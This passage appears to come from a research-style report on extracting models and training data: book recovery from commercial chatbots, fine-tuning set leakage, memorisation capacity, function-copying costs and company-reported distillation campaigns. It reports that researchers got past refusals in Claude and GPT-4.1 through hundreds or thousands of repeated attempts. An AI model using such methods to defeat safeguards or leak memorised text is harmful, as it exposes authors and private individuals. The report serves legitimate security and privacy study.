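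This result is consistent with the evidence from books, because a famous novel is quoted and copied all over the web, whereas Morris and colleagues made sure that no passage occurred twice. But it does mean that a short match is weak evidence, and that a researcher needs to know how often the method would "extract" text the model cannot have seen. Cooper and colleagues ran this check with four books published in 2025, after the Llama models were trained. Only copyright notices and popular quotations passed their threshold. For one of these books, the most probable of about 62,000 passages had a probability of around $10^{-14}$%, 13 orders of magnitude below the threshold. Their estimates are therefore more likely to understate memorisation than to overstate it.

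A long exact match is convincing evidence that an output came from the training data, but checking for one requires another copy of the text. An attacker who can check a page of a novel against the book did not need the model to get that page. The outputs that would be most valuable are the hardest to verify. If a model produces an unfamiliar name with a telephone number, the number may be a real one from the training data or a plausible invention, and the attacker has nothing to compare it with.

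The attacker could instead use membership inference, which checks whether the model gives the candidate an unusually high probability. Morris and colleagues found that this works well when a model is large relative to its training set. In one of their tests, it identified training examples almost perfectly even though the model reproduced none of them. But they estimate that membership inference does no better than guessing on the average example once a model has been trained on at least 100 tokens per parameter. A model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens has had about 1,900 tokens per parameter.

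### Whole books

Recovered text is easiest to verify when the researcher is looking for a known work, and the largest recoveries have been of known works. Cooper and colleagues got Llama 3.1 70B to reproduce the first Harry Potter book almost perfectly from its opening few words. Because Meta publishes the model's weights, the researchers could run it themselves and have a program compare several possible continuations at each step. Companies that offer models as commercial services don't give users that control, and they train their models to refuse requests for copyrighted text.

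Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tried to recover books through four commercial services in August and September 2025. They gave each model only the opening words of a book, asked it to continue, and kept asking until the model refused or reached the end, or the query budget ran out. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied at once. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused at first. For the first Harry Potter book, getting past the refusals took 258 attempts with Claude and 5,179 with GPT-4.1.

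Models often skip or change a few words, so Ahmed and colleagues needed a measure that allows for small differences but excludes chance matches. Their program finds stretches where the output and the book agree word for word, joins neighbouring stretches separated by a few words, and discards any result with fewer than 100 matching words. The share recovered is the number of remaining words divided by the length of the book. A continuation of *A Game of Thrones* by GPT-4.1 used the right characters and followed the plot, but scored zero because the wording was different. The table gives the results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*.

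| Model | Share of the book recovered | Requests to continue | Cost (US dollars) | Longest passage (words) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 480 | 119.97 | 6,658 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 171 | 2.44 | 9,070 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 52 | 8.16 | 6,337 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 31 | 1.37 | 821 |

These costs cover the requests to continue but not the attempts to get past refusals. They depend more on the provider's prices and the length of the conversation than on how much text the model reproduces. Extracting over 94% of *Frankenstein* from Claude cost $55.41, while extracting 1.3% of *A Game of Thrones*, or about 3,700 words, from Grok 3 cost $42.36.

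These figures are weak evidence about a typical book. Ahmed and colleagues mostly chose titles that Llama 3.1 70B was known to have memorised heavily, adjusted the settings separately for each model, and reported the best run for each book. Even so, most of their experiments recovered no more than 10% of the book. Claude reproduced four books almost in full, including *1984* and *The Great Gatsby*. They recovered nothing from any model for *The Duchess War*, one of the 13 books, or for a novel published on 31 July 2025 that they included as a control.

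A low share of recovered text can also understate how much a model has memorised. GPT-4.1 stopped at the end of the first chapter of the Harry Potter book. The researchers recovered more when they started again at each chapter with its first sentence and repeated requests that the model had refused, but this required more effort and more of the original text.

The attack matters in practice because of copyright law, where courts are considering whether a model that can reproduce a work contains a copy of it. As Cooper and colleagues remark, "there are easier and more effective ways to pirate a book". Their own experiments cost less than 120 dollars.

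### Questions from a fine-tuning set

A company's fine-tuning data could be a more attractive target, since it is often small, expensive to write and unavailable elsewhere. In *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (September 2026), Furukawa and Oprea reported recovering up to 19.31% of the questions in such a set nearly word for word. Their attacker sees only the text that the finished model returns, but has the unusual advantage of having contributed some of the training examples, which the developer collected from the public.

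In the main experiments, the attacker supplied 100 of 5,140 examples, about 2%. Some of these trained the model to write a question when asked for one on a given topic. When it was then asked for questions on topics that other contributors had covered, it often produced their questions. The attacker needed to know the general field, here mathematics and programming, but not which base model the developer had used. The table shows the results for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and a set of mathematics questions.

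| Condition | Questions recovered nearly word for word |
|---|---|
| Base model, before fine-tuning | 0.51% |
| Fine-tuned without the attacker's examples | 1.84% |
| Fine-tuned with the attacker's examples | 6.48% |
| The same, with ten times as many queries | 19.31% |

The first row shows the verification problem again. The base model had not been fine-tuned on these questions, yet 0.51% of them had a close match among its outputs, either because it could generate similar questions or because they were in its earlier training data. Most of the other recoveries must come from fine-tuning, but the researchers could identify them only because they had the original set. An attacker would not have that set, only a large number of generated questions, most of them not genuine.

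Recovering the questions took a very large number of outputs. The researchers used about 400 topics, and their largest budget allowed an average of 1,000 outputs per topic, or up to 400,000 in all. They recovered roughly 970 of the 5,040 questions that other people had contributed, or one for about every 400 outputs. With a tenth of the budget, they recovered one for about every 120 outputs, so the remaining questions were becoming harder to recover. At the smaller budget, recovery rates for the other three models on the same questions ranged from 2.77% to 8.44%.

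The developer in these experiments trained the model to predict the questions as well as the answers. When Furukawa and Oprea limited the training loss to the answers, as in the loss given earlier for copying a language model, near-verbatim recovery fell for every model they tested. The attacker's contributions then increased recovery only slightly in three of four cases. The 19.31% figure would therefore be much too high for a developer who trains only on answers or accepts no outside contributions.

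Furukawa and Oprea also collected the target's answers to recovered questions and used the pairs to fine-tune a copy. They scored each model's answers to new questions by how much the wording overlapped with reference answers. The base model scored 24.0 and the target 32.5. A copy trained on questions from the attack scored 31.0, and one trained on questions from a target without the attacker's contributions scored 30.3, so recovering more of the real questions hardly improved the copy. The researchers helped both copies by choosing the recovered questions closest to the originals.

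### Why a large model can't contain its whole training set

More queries can recover only what the weights hold, which for a large language model is a very small part of the training set. Morris and colleagues measured how much a model can hold by training small models on random tokens, which contain no patterns to learn. Each token came from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it carried $\log_2 2048 = 11$ bits, and a sequence of 64 tokens carried 704 bits. If a trained model's predictions allow a compression program to store one of these sequences in 104 bits, the model holds the other 600 bits.

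Adding up the bits for all sequences gives the total that the model has memorised. Morris and colleagues increased the number of sequences until this total stopped rising. A model with 6.86 million parameters levelled off at about 25.1 million bits, or 3.66 bits per parameter, equivalent to about 36,000 complete sequences. Across models of different shapes, the average was 3.51 bits per parameter with 16-bit parameters and 3.83 with 32-bit parameters. Morris and colleagues summarise this as about 3.6.

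At that rate, a model with 8 billion parameters can hold

$$8 \times 10^9 \times 3.6 = 28.8 \times 10^9 \text{ bits} = 3.6 \text{ GB}.$$

An English token averages about four characters, so 15 trillion tokens of training text take up roughly 60 TB, nearly 17,000 times as much. Morris and colleagues give about 7 TB for the same number of tokens, but that is less than half a byte per token, which seems too low for uncompressed text.

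The comparison with 60 TB exaggerates the gap, because ordinary text is far more predictable than random tokens. A model that has learned English can predict the "u" after a "q", and often whole words, without storing them separately. If good compression reduces text to one bit per character, the training set shrinks to 7.5 TB, which is close to the lower figure but still about 2,000 times the model's capacity. If nine-tenths of the text repeated the rest, the ratio would be about 200. The entire set would fit only if the model's general knowledge of language made the text so predictable that reconstructing it took only one stored bit per 520 tokens.

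The figure of 3.6 bits is less certain than the conclusion. Morris and colleagues measured it on models with at most 20 million parameters, 400 times fewer than the model in this calculation, and training may not have used their full capacity. Other estimates are lower. Allen-Zhu and Li found about 2 bits per parameter when they trained models on made-up facts, according to *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026). *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) used random labels and found about 0.8 for its own family of models. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) measured adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that can be trained while the model itself stays unchanged, and found a lower bound of 2 bits per parameter for one model.

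The next table applies these estimates to the 8-billion-parameter model. The last row assumes that all 16 bits of each parameter store training text, which is impossible in practice because the model would have no room for anything else.

| Bits per parameter | Capacity | Share of 60 TB of raw text | Share of 7.5 TB of compressed text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.8 GB | 0.001% | 0.01% |
| 2 | 2 GB | 0.003% | 0.03% |
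| 3.6 | 3.6 GB | 0.006% | 0.05% |
| 16 | 16 GB | 0.03% | 0.2% |

Even in the last row, the model could hold only about 1/470 of the compressed text, so the argument against recovering the whole training set holds whichever estimate is right. It also applies to an attacker who has the weights, since they contain no more information than the file that stores them.

A model could still store many individual works within the same limit. *The Great Gatsby* has 270,870 characters, which would take about 34 kilobytes at one bit per character. A capacity of 3.6 GB would be enough for more than 100,000 books of that length if the model stored nothing else. Extracting a whole book is therefore compatible with the capacity limit, and doing so once is not evidence that an attacker could recover the rest of the training set by continuing.

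### Small networks that hold most of their data

A network can take up more storage than its training data when the training set is small. In *Reconstructing Training Data from Trained Neural Networks*, Haim, Vardi and colleagues (2022) recovered training images from the weights of image classifiers. One classifier had learned to distinguish animals from vehicles using 500 small colour images. It had two hidden layers of 1,000 neurons each and about 4 million parameters, which take up 16 MB at 32 bits each, while the images took up only 1.5 MB.

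The attack relies on a mathematical result about certain ReLU networks that sort inputs into two classes, labelled $y = 1$ and $y = -1$. If training continues long after the network has classified every example correctly, the direction of its weights approaches one that satisfies

$$\theta = \sum_i \lambda_i\, y_i\, \nabla_\theta f_\theta(x_i), \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0.$$

Here $\nabla_\theta f_\theta(x_i)$ lists how much a slight change in each parameter would change the output for training image $x_i$. In the equation, the weights are a weighted sum of contributions from the training images. An attacker who has $\theta$ can start with random images and adjust them, together with the values of $\lambda_i$, until the two sides agree as closely as possible. For the network above, this means finding about 1.5 million pixel values from about 4 million equations, one for each parameter.

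Haim and colleagues recovered many recognisable training images in this way, but not all 500. The value of $\lambda_i$ is zero for any image that the network classifies by a wide margin, so only the images closest to the boundary between the classes contribute to the sum, and the attack cannot find the rest. Real training also stops before the equation holds exactly, which makes the recovered images less accurate.

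This attack requires the weights, so an attacker who can only send queries would have to extract them first. The largest network in the complete extractions described earlier had about 100,000 parameters, one-fortieth as many as this classifier.

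## Why copying the function costs less, and where it does not

An attacker who copies a function can tolerate errors, learn from most queries and check the result by querying the target again. An attacker who wants the training data usually can't do any of these things, and must also distinguish between very different training sets that can produce nearly the same function. All four differences make copying the function easier, but each has limits.

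### An approximate copy is useful

A copied model that answers 95% of questions as well as the target is nearly as useful to a thief as the target, but a telephone number extracted from the training data is useless if one digit is wrong.

The copy's responses don't need to be worded like the target's. In *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used six attacks to copy Llama 3.3 70B, an open Meta model with 70 billion parameters, into a Llama model with 8 billion. Each attack used 1,000 queries and only the text of the target's responses. They measured the copies' average accuracy on six tests and compared their responses to open-ended prompts with the target's using BERTScore, which is about 0 for unrelated sentences and 1 for identical ones. The table shows three of the attacks.

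| Attack | Average accuracy | Similarity to the target's responses |
|---|---|---|
| Training on the target's full responses | 61.10% | 0.337 |
| Model Leeching, which keeps only the answers | 61.05% | 0.073 |
| QEDKS, which adds follow-up questions | 59.10% | 0.349 |

Model Leeching matched the first attack's accuracy almost exactly, but its responses barely resembled the target's. The scores do not measure how much the queries contributed, because Meta had already trained the smaller model to follow instructions, and that model could presumably answer many of the test questions before the attack.

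Extracted training data does not always have to be exact either. A paraphrase can reveal a patient's diagnosis as well as the original sentence. Exactness matters most for passwords, contact details and claims of copyright infringement. A rough copy of a model's function, however, is less useful for reconnaissance than for theft.

### Different training data can give the same function

Suppose a developer fits the one-parameter model $y = wx$ to some data by least squares, which gives $w = \sum xy / \sum x^2$. The points (1, 2) and (2, 4) give $w = 10/5 = 2$, and so do the points (1, 3) and (2, 3.5). An attacker can learn from queries that the model doubles its input, but no number of queries will reveal which pair of points the developer used.

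Function extraction provides evidence that large networks trained on different text can behave in nearly the same way. Krishna and colleagues trained their copy of a film-review classifier on Wikipedia text labelled by the target, and the copy agreed with the target on 94.9% of real reviews. If two such different collections of text lead to nearly the same behaviour, an attacker can infer little from that behaviour about which collection the target learned from.

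This argument applies to ordinary behaviour, not to memorised passages. Two language models could give the same answer to almost every question even if only one can reproduce a particular page of a novel. The ambiguity therefore prevents an attacker from inferring a model's training set from its general behaviour, but it doesn't protect a page the model has memorised.

### Most queries help the copier

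Almost every output gives an attacker some information about the function, but most contain no training text that the attacker can identify. At their largest query budget, Furukawa and Oprea recovered one fine-tuning question for about every 400 outputs, whereas an attacker building a copy could have trained on all 400.

But more queries do not reliably make a better copy. Liu and colleagues repeated four of their attacks with 100, 1,000 and 10,000 queries. When they trained on the target's full responses, accuracy stayed about the same, but at 10,000 queries the copy's responses became much less similar to the target's. With Model Leeching and QEDKS, accuracy fell. They attribute these differences to how each attack chooses its queries and uses the responses. The attacker pays the same fee for a response whether or not it is useful.

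### Checking the result

To measure fidelity, an attacker can send the target new inputs and count how often the copy agrees. If they agree on 950 out of 1,000, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.95 \times 0.05}{1000}} \approx 0.007,$$

so the true fidelity on inputs of that kind is probably between 93.6% and 96.4%. The result says nothing about other kinds of input. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks that exploit explanations of a model's decisions, points out that a copied decision tree can score high fidelity on natural test data and still lack branches that the data never reached.

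No similar test exists for extracted data, because querying the target again only shows that it produces the same text again. *Beyond Indistinguishability* (2026) reports that both fine-tuned and pre-trained models could, with little effort, be made to produce verbatim certain texts that were not in their training data. Ahmed and colleagues reduced the risk of such false positives by choosing books that they knew to be in widely used training collections, and they could check the output against their own copies. Of the four differences, this one seems the hardest for an attacker to get around, since neither a larger budget nor a better model supplies the original text.

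### What a million exchanges cost

The total cost of copying a language model through a paid interface is

$$C = N\,(t_{\text{in}}\,p_{\text{in}} + t_{\text{out}}\,p_{\text{out}}) + C_{\text{training}} + C_{\text{data}} + C_{\text{labour}}.$$

Here $N$ is the number of exchanges, $t_{\text{in}}$ and $t_{\text{out}}$ are the average numbers of input and output tokens in each, and $p_{\text{in}}$ and $p_{\text{out}}$ are the prices per token. Take one million exchanges with 500 input tokens and 2,000 output tokens each, and assume prices of 4 dollars per million input tokens and 20 dollars per million output tokens:

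- Input: 500 million tokens cost 2,000 dollars.
- Output: 2 billion tokens cost 40,000 dollars.

The fees come to 42,000 dollars, or 4.2 cents per exchange. Halving the length of the responses would save 20,000 dollars, while halving the length of the prompts would save only 1,000. Queries to image classifiers have cost about a thirtieth as much as these exchanges. *Towards Security Threats of Deep Learning Systems* (He, Meng and colleagues, 2019) lists prices of 1,300 dollars per million queries for Amazon's image recognition and 1,500 for Google's.

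The other terms are harder to estimate. The s1 experiment took about 7 processor-hours to fine-tune a 32-billion-parameter model on 1,000 examples. At the same rate, a million examples would take 7,000 processor-hours, or 21,000 dollars at 3 dollars per hour. This is a rough figure, because training time also depends on the length of the examples and the number of passes over them. Prompts may cost nothing if public collections suit the purpose. Labour could easily be the largest item. Two engineers working for three months at an assumed 15,000 dollars a month each would cost 90,000 dollars. That would bring the total to 153,000 dollars, with query fees making up just over a quarter.

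The formula leaves out the cost of the base model because the attacker downloads it for free. An attacker who had to train one first would face much higher costs.

### The price of a megabyte of training text

The 2 billion output tokens amount to about 8 GB of text at four characters per token, so the copier pays roughly 5 dollars per megabyte. The results of Ahmed and colleagues imply a comparable price for training text. By their figures, 4.0% of the first Harry Potter book is about 3,200 words, so the whole book is about 80,000 words, or 480 kilobytes at six characters per word, including spaces.

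| Model and book | Words recovered | Fees (US dollars) | Dollars per megabyte |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, *Harry Potter* | 61,000 | 2.44 | 7 |
| Grok 3, *Harry Potter* | 56,000 | 8.16 | 24 |
| GPT-4.1, *Harry Potter* | 3,200 | 1.37 | 71 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, *Harry Potter* | 77,000 | 119.97 | 261 |
| Grok 3, *A Game of Thrones* | 3,700 | 42.36 | 1,900 |
| GPT-4.1, *A Game of Thrones* | 0 | 0.16 | no price |

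Excluding fees for attempts to get past refusals, extracting a megabyte of *Harry Potter* from Gemini cost little more than collecting a megabyte of responses to train a copy. The advantage of copying the model is that nearly any text on a suitable topic will do.

Multiplying these prices up to a whole training set does not give a meaningful cost estimate. For 60 TB of text, the Gemini price gives about 400 million dollars and the Claude price about 16 billion. But the prices come mostly from books that the researchers chose because another model had memorised them heavily, and a large language model has room for only a tiny part of its training text. Once an attacker has extracted the memorised part, further queries recover nothing, as the last row of the table illustrates, so no budget would be enough to recover the rest.

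The amount of training data recovered also depends on the method. For *The Great Gatsby* and Llama 2 70B, *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) reports an extraction rate of 7.24% when only the model's most likely continuation counts and 20.91% when less likely ones count too. If both methods cost the same, a price per megabyte based on the first would be about three times too high for an attacker who could use the second.

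### The three attacks side by side

The next table lists the ranges from the experiments above. The parameter prices use Google's lowest 2016 rate, except the last layer's, which is the reported cost.

| | Function | Parameters | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries | 250 to 1.3 million for image classifiers; about 9,000 to 470,000 for BERT models | 3 million for 100,480 weights from exact numbers; 106 billion for 13,984 weights from labels | 31 to 480 requests to continue one book; up to 400,000 outputs for 970 fine-tuning questions |
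| Money | 5 to 516 dollars for one language task; 42,000 dollars in fees for the million exchanges above | About 1,500 dollars from exact numbers; about 53 million dollars from labels; under 20 dollars for the last layer of two OpenAI models | 1.37 to 119.97 dollars for one book; about 200 dollars for 10,000 passages |
| Prior knowledge | Suitable inputs and usually a pretrained base model | Usually the architecture, and an interface that accepts very precise inputs | The opening of a known work or the topic of the data, and another copy for checking |
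| Completeness | 72.5% to 94.9% agreement for BERT models | Almost complete for small networks; one layer of large ones | 4.0% to 95.8% of one famous book; up to 19.31% of one set of fine-tuning questions |
| Largest model attacked | Commercial chat models, for some tasks; 70 billion parameters where the size is known | About 100,000 weights for a complete extraction | Commercial chat models of undisclosed size |

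These figures come from attackers with very different starting points, so they show orders of magnitude at best. *SoK* does not rank attacks across papers for this reason. It adds that even a "query" can vary, because a service that explains its decisions may run the model many times for a single request. It recommends plotting fidelity against the number of queries and comparing attacks at the same fidelity.

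The lowest prices in the table are for a few thousand words of a novel and for one layer of a language model. Copying the function, which yields a model that does most of what the target does, is cheapest only when compared with extracting all of the target's weights or the whole training set. Even then, very simple models are an exception. An attacker can solve a logistic regression with two inputs exactly in three queries, while training an approximate copy would take more queries and give a worse result.

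### What the attacker already has

Many attacks that need few queries depend on the attacker already having data similar to the target's training data. *Model Extraction Attacks against Recurrent Neural Networks* (Takemura, Yanai and Fujiwara, 2020) reports a copy that recognised handwritten digits with 97.5% accuracy, compared with 97.3% for the target. The attacker started with 20% of the training data, correctly labelled. Someone with thousands of labelled digits could train a good classifier without querying the target, so the 97.5% does not by itself show how much the queries helped.

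Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Labeling Oracles*, tested how much attackers on classifiers really save. In their model, an attack pays off if

$$n_a(l_a + c_a) < n(l + c),$$

where $n$ is the number of examples the owner used, $l$ the price of labelling one and $c$ the price of collecting one. The letters with the subscript $a$ are the attacker's numbers, so $l_a$ is the price of a query. For CIFAR-10, they assume that anyone can collect the 60,000 images free from the web. Amazon's labelling service would charge 4 cents per image, or 2,400 dollars in total.

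Having people label the whole dataset would cost about 2,400 dollars, so a data-free attack with 20 million queries costs less only if each query costs less than 0.012 cents. At Amazon's 2019 price for image recognition, 0.13 cents per query, the queries would cost 26,000 dollars, more than ten times as much. An attacker who needs only 3,000 real images breaks even at 80 cents per query, but could have people label those images for 120 dollars, or 4 cents each.

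The experiments measured how the copy's accuracy depended on in-distribution data, meaning inputs of the same kind as the target's training data. The baseline attacker had a random share of the target's training examples and sent only those to the target. Other attackers added unrelated queries until the total equalled the size of the target's training set. For CIFAR-10, the unrelated queries were random pixels, photographs from other datasets or, in one variant, 20 million synthetic images. For MNLI, the sentence-pair task that Krishna and colleagues also attacked, they were random letters, random words or sentences from Wikipedia. The targets returned complete probabilities, which helps the attacker.

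| | CIFAR-10 accuracy | MNLI accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Target | 95.54% | 83.64% |
| Copy, 10% of the training data | 79.21% | 77.85% |
| Copy, 50% of the training data | 92.09% | 81.94% |

Unrelated queries helped most when the attacker had little real data. They improved the copy's accuracy by up to 50% when the attacker had 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images, but by at most 1.4% when the attacker had half of them. Shafran and colleagues also repeated their tests on three of the Knockoff Nets targets, where they compared random query selection with the adaptive strategy. They concluded that access to in-distribution data matters more than how queries are chosen.

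They then trained copies on the same images using either the target's probabilities, only its labels, or the original human labels. All three gave nearly the same accuracy, and with 30% of the training data the copies also learned equally fast. The attacker therefore gained little from the target beyond not having to label the images. Probabilities made a large difference only when the attacker's data was poor. With 1% of the real images and random pixels for the remaining queries, using probabilities instead of labels alone raised accuracy from 26.43% to 47.24%. With 10% of the real images, accuracy rose only from 81.31% to 82.56%.

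Shafran and colleagues' strongest conclusion is that an attacker cannot reduce both the data and the queries they need. To test this, they modified the targets so that a second module gave a consistent but wrong answer whenever the target was not confident about an input. Attackers who used unrelated queries then learned false patterns, and their copies' accuracy fell towards that of the baseline attacker, sometimes below it.

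If a straight line through the origin separates two classes over the whole range of inputs, an attacker can find it from two points, even if both are far from the inputs that matter. If the line bends outside the relevant range, the attacker has to map the bends too, because they don't know which part is relevant. In Shafran and colleagues' example, the number of points needed rises from 2 to 6 with one extra segment on each side, and to 10 with more segments.

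The result holds for the modified targets, but companies do not normally modify their services this way. The change was also drastic, reducing the CIFAR-10 target's accuracy from 95.5% to 60.4% at one setting. It had less effect on MNLI when the unrelated queries contained real words, because those words also occur in the task's sentences. Against the unmodified targets, attackers with little real data did gain from unrelated queries. The evidence therefore supports the narrower claim that in-distribution data is the most valuable thing an attacker can have, and that how well other data can replace it depends on how similar the two are.

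### Whether pretrained models change this

Tests on Knockoff Nets targets, in which the copies were pretrained on ImageNet, suggest that a pretrained base model only partly makes up for the data an attacker lacks. Shafran and colleagues found that the attacker could match the target almost completely in most cases, but only with more than half of the target's training data. ImageNet photographs helped attackers who had little real data, especially for indoor scenes and everyday objects, which are common in ImageNet.

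In *Attackers Can Do Better*, Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2025) present stronger evidence that pretraining helps. They attacked three CIFAR-10 classifiers that returned only labels, using 180 combinations of copy architecture, data, number of queries and selection method. Two of the three copy architectures started from ImageNet-trained weights. They sent at most 45,000 queries, using the original training images, similar images from another collection, or artificial ones from Stable Diffusion, a public image generator. With artificial images, the copies performed about as well as those from earlier data-free attacks but used a hundredth of the queries.

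Such an attacker needs neither the target's data nor millions of queries. Shafran and colleagues considered this combination impossible when unrelated queries reveal little. The two results are compatible because artificial pictures of cats and trucks closely resemble the images in CIFAR-10, so they are not unrelated queries. An image generator would help little if the target classified something that public image collections rarely show.

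*Marich* (Karmakar and Basu, 2023) reports that 1,000 to 8,500 queries from public datasets, different from the private training data, produced copies with about 60% to 95% of the target's accuracy. If the target is right 90% of the time, such copies would be right about 54% to 86% of the time. Public data can therefore be enough, but the attacker may not know beforehand whether it will be.

The need for in-distribution data is a much smaller obstacle for language models, because their inputs are questions and instructions, which are plentiful. Liu and colleagues took theirs from a public collection of a million chat conversations and eleven public sets of questions. Good answers are the expensive part, and the target provides them. Each exchange in the budget above costs 4.2 cents, about the same as one human label for a CIFAR-10 image, but it returns about 1,500 words of worked solution.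 A person would charge many times more to write that. Using a target only as a source of labels can therefore save a great deal when copying a language model, but very little when copying a simple image classifier.

Specialised fields fall between the two. Shafran and colleagues mention medical data, which is expensive to collect and label. An attacker without scans would gain little from access to a medical classifier, but a hospital with thousands of unlabelled scans could save a lot of specialists' time by copying the classifier.

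### A record can cost less than a copy

An attacker who wants a particular passage may need only a few queries. If each attempt costs $q$ and produces the right text with probability $p$, the expected cost is $q/p$. At the prices assumed above, one attempt with a 50-token prompt and a 50-token continuation costs 0.12 cents. The table applies this formula to three probabilities that Cooper and colleagues reported for passages from books.

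| Passage | Probability of the exact continuation | Expected attempts | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quotation from *The Great Gatsby* | 35.2% | 3 | 0.3 cents |
| A passage at the threshold for extraction | 0.1% | 1,000 | 1.20 dollars |
| The likeliest passage from a book published after training | $10^{-14}$% | $10^{16}$ | 12 trillion dollars |

Extracting the first passage of training data costs less than any copy of a language model could, but extracting the last would cost more than anyone could pay. The calculation favours the attacker because it assumes that the service will continue a text on request and that the attacker recognises the right continuation. Getting past a refusal can also take thousands of attempts. But if a model has memorised someone's address and reveals it on request, that person loses their privacy even though copying the function costs less than extracting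 all the training data.

### Rare inputs can make a copy expensive

A copy can agree with the original model on almost every input and still miss every case the attacker cares about. Suppose a bank's classifier flags one transaction in 10,000 as fraudulent. A copy that never flags anything agrees with it 99.99% of the time. An attacker sampling ordinary transactions would need about a million queries to collect 100 flagged examples.

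Checking for rare behaviour has the same problem. If a language model behaves unusually on one prompt in a million, an attacker who sends random prompts needs about 3 million for a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour once. At 4.2 cents each, they would cost $126,000, three times the fees for the whole training set of a million exchanges. An attacker who can guess what triggers the behaviour could find it with a few queries, so prior knowledge again lowers the cost.

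The target's mistakes are also hard to copy. Oliynyk and colleagues found that copies reproduce a target's correct answers much better than its incorrect ones, so an accurate target is easier to copy with high fidelity than an inaccurate one. This is probably because a copy can learn correct answers from the general pattern of the data, whereas many errors are specific to one network.

In theory, the number of examples needed to make a high-fidelity copy has no useful upper limit. Jagielski and colleagues cite a proof that, for deep networks with random weights, this number grows exponentially with the number of layers under a broad class of learning methods that includes ordinary training. Copying usually works because real networks have learned patterns that a copy can learn too, but the proof suggests that any behaviour that follows no such pattern could be much harder to copy.

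## Copying campaigns reported by AI companies

In 2026, American AI companies reported that competitors were copying their language models using far more queries than any experiment described above. The reports are based on the companies' own records, so they cover the queries in much more detail than the models trained on the answers.

### Three laboratories in February

Three Chinese companies generated over 16 million exchanges with Claude, a family of models made by the American company Anthropic, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026). Anthropic gave a separate count for each company and listed the abilities it believed the company wanted to copy.

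| Company | Exchanges | Abilities sought |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Reasoning; grading answers against set criteria; finding replies to politically sensitive questions that would pass censorship |
| Moonshot AI, developer of the Kimi models | over 3.4 million | Multi-step work with software tools; coding and data analysis; operating a computer; interpreting images |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | Multi-step coding; using and coordinating tools |

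MiniMax accounted for about four-fifths of the exchanges and DeepSeek for about 1%. A small campaign can still be useful, depending on what the copier asks for. DeepSeek had Claude grade answers, using it as a reward model for reinforcement learning. Sun and colleagues copied most of a judge's preferences with 600 queries, so even a few thousand grades among DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges could have been valuable.

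Anthropic noticed MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

### Seven laboratories in September

In its September report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, Anthropic accused seven laboratories based in China of running copying campaigns and gave volumes for five. The periods differ greatly in length, so the last column of the table shows the average daily volume, counting May to July as 92 days.

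| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba (Qwen models) | May to July | over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | over 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu, also called Z.ai (GLM models) | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi (MiMo models) | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | 20,000 |

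The five volumes add up to about 190 million exchanges. DeepSeek's two-week total is about 80 times the figure Anthropic published for it in February. The totals alone don't show whether DeepSeek sent far more queries than before or Anthropic became better at recognising them.

Anthropic had already accused Alibaba in a letter to two US senators dated 10 June. According to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba*, the letter reported more than 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. This period overlaps with the one in the September report, so the two figures should not be added. At least 122 million of the 151 million exchanges must have taken place after 5 June or been attributed only after the letter.

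Anthropic says that Alibaba wanted the reasoning traces of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, mainly for software engineering and other long, multi-step tasks, and used them to train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. Not every exchange produces a new training example. Zhipu used most of the 3 million exchanges that Anthropic traced to it over ten days in June to clean up text it had already collected. Zhipu also had Claude write tasks, judge answers and filter training data, and Alibaba used Claude to help develop the software and training environments for its own models.

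Moonshot, DeepSeek and Xiaomi also sent Claude conversations from their own users, according to Anthropic. In one ten-day period, Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude and displayed the answers as if Kimi had written them. A company that does this gets a free supply of the kind of prompts its own model will have to answer, which Shafran and colleagues found to be an attacker's most valuable asset. The formula in the previous section does not include the users' loss of privacy. Anthropic found names, email addresses and company data from hundreds of people in the forwarded conversations, and considers it unlikely that these people knew.

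Anthropic gives no volumes for the other two laboratories, SenseTime and MiniMax. SenseTime trained partly on transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude that it bought from data vendors. A company that buys transcripts can train a copy without querying the target, so a count of its queries would understate how much it had copied.

### Google and OpenAI

Google reported a much smaller campaign against its Gemini models. In its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*, published on 12 February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group counted over 100,000 prompts that tried to make Gemini reveal its full reasoning traces. Google inferred from the wide variety of tasks in the prompts that the senders wanted to reproduce Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English. Google says its systems recognised the attack in real time and protected the traces, so the senders probably obtained far fewer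 than 100,000 traces.

Google did not name the senders, but it attributed such attempts in general to private companies and researchers around the world. It reported no direct attacks on frontier models in 2025 by the state-backed hacking groups it tracks. Anthropic's reports, by contrast, name only Chinese companies.

In a memo to a committee of the US House of Representatives, also dated 12 February, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American companies' work, according to Bloomberg's account in Taipei Times (2026). OpenAI also said, in a passage quoted by The News International, that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect the outputs of American models for distillation.

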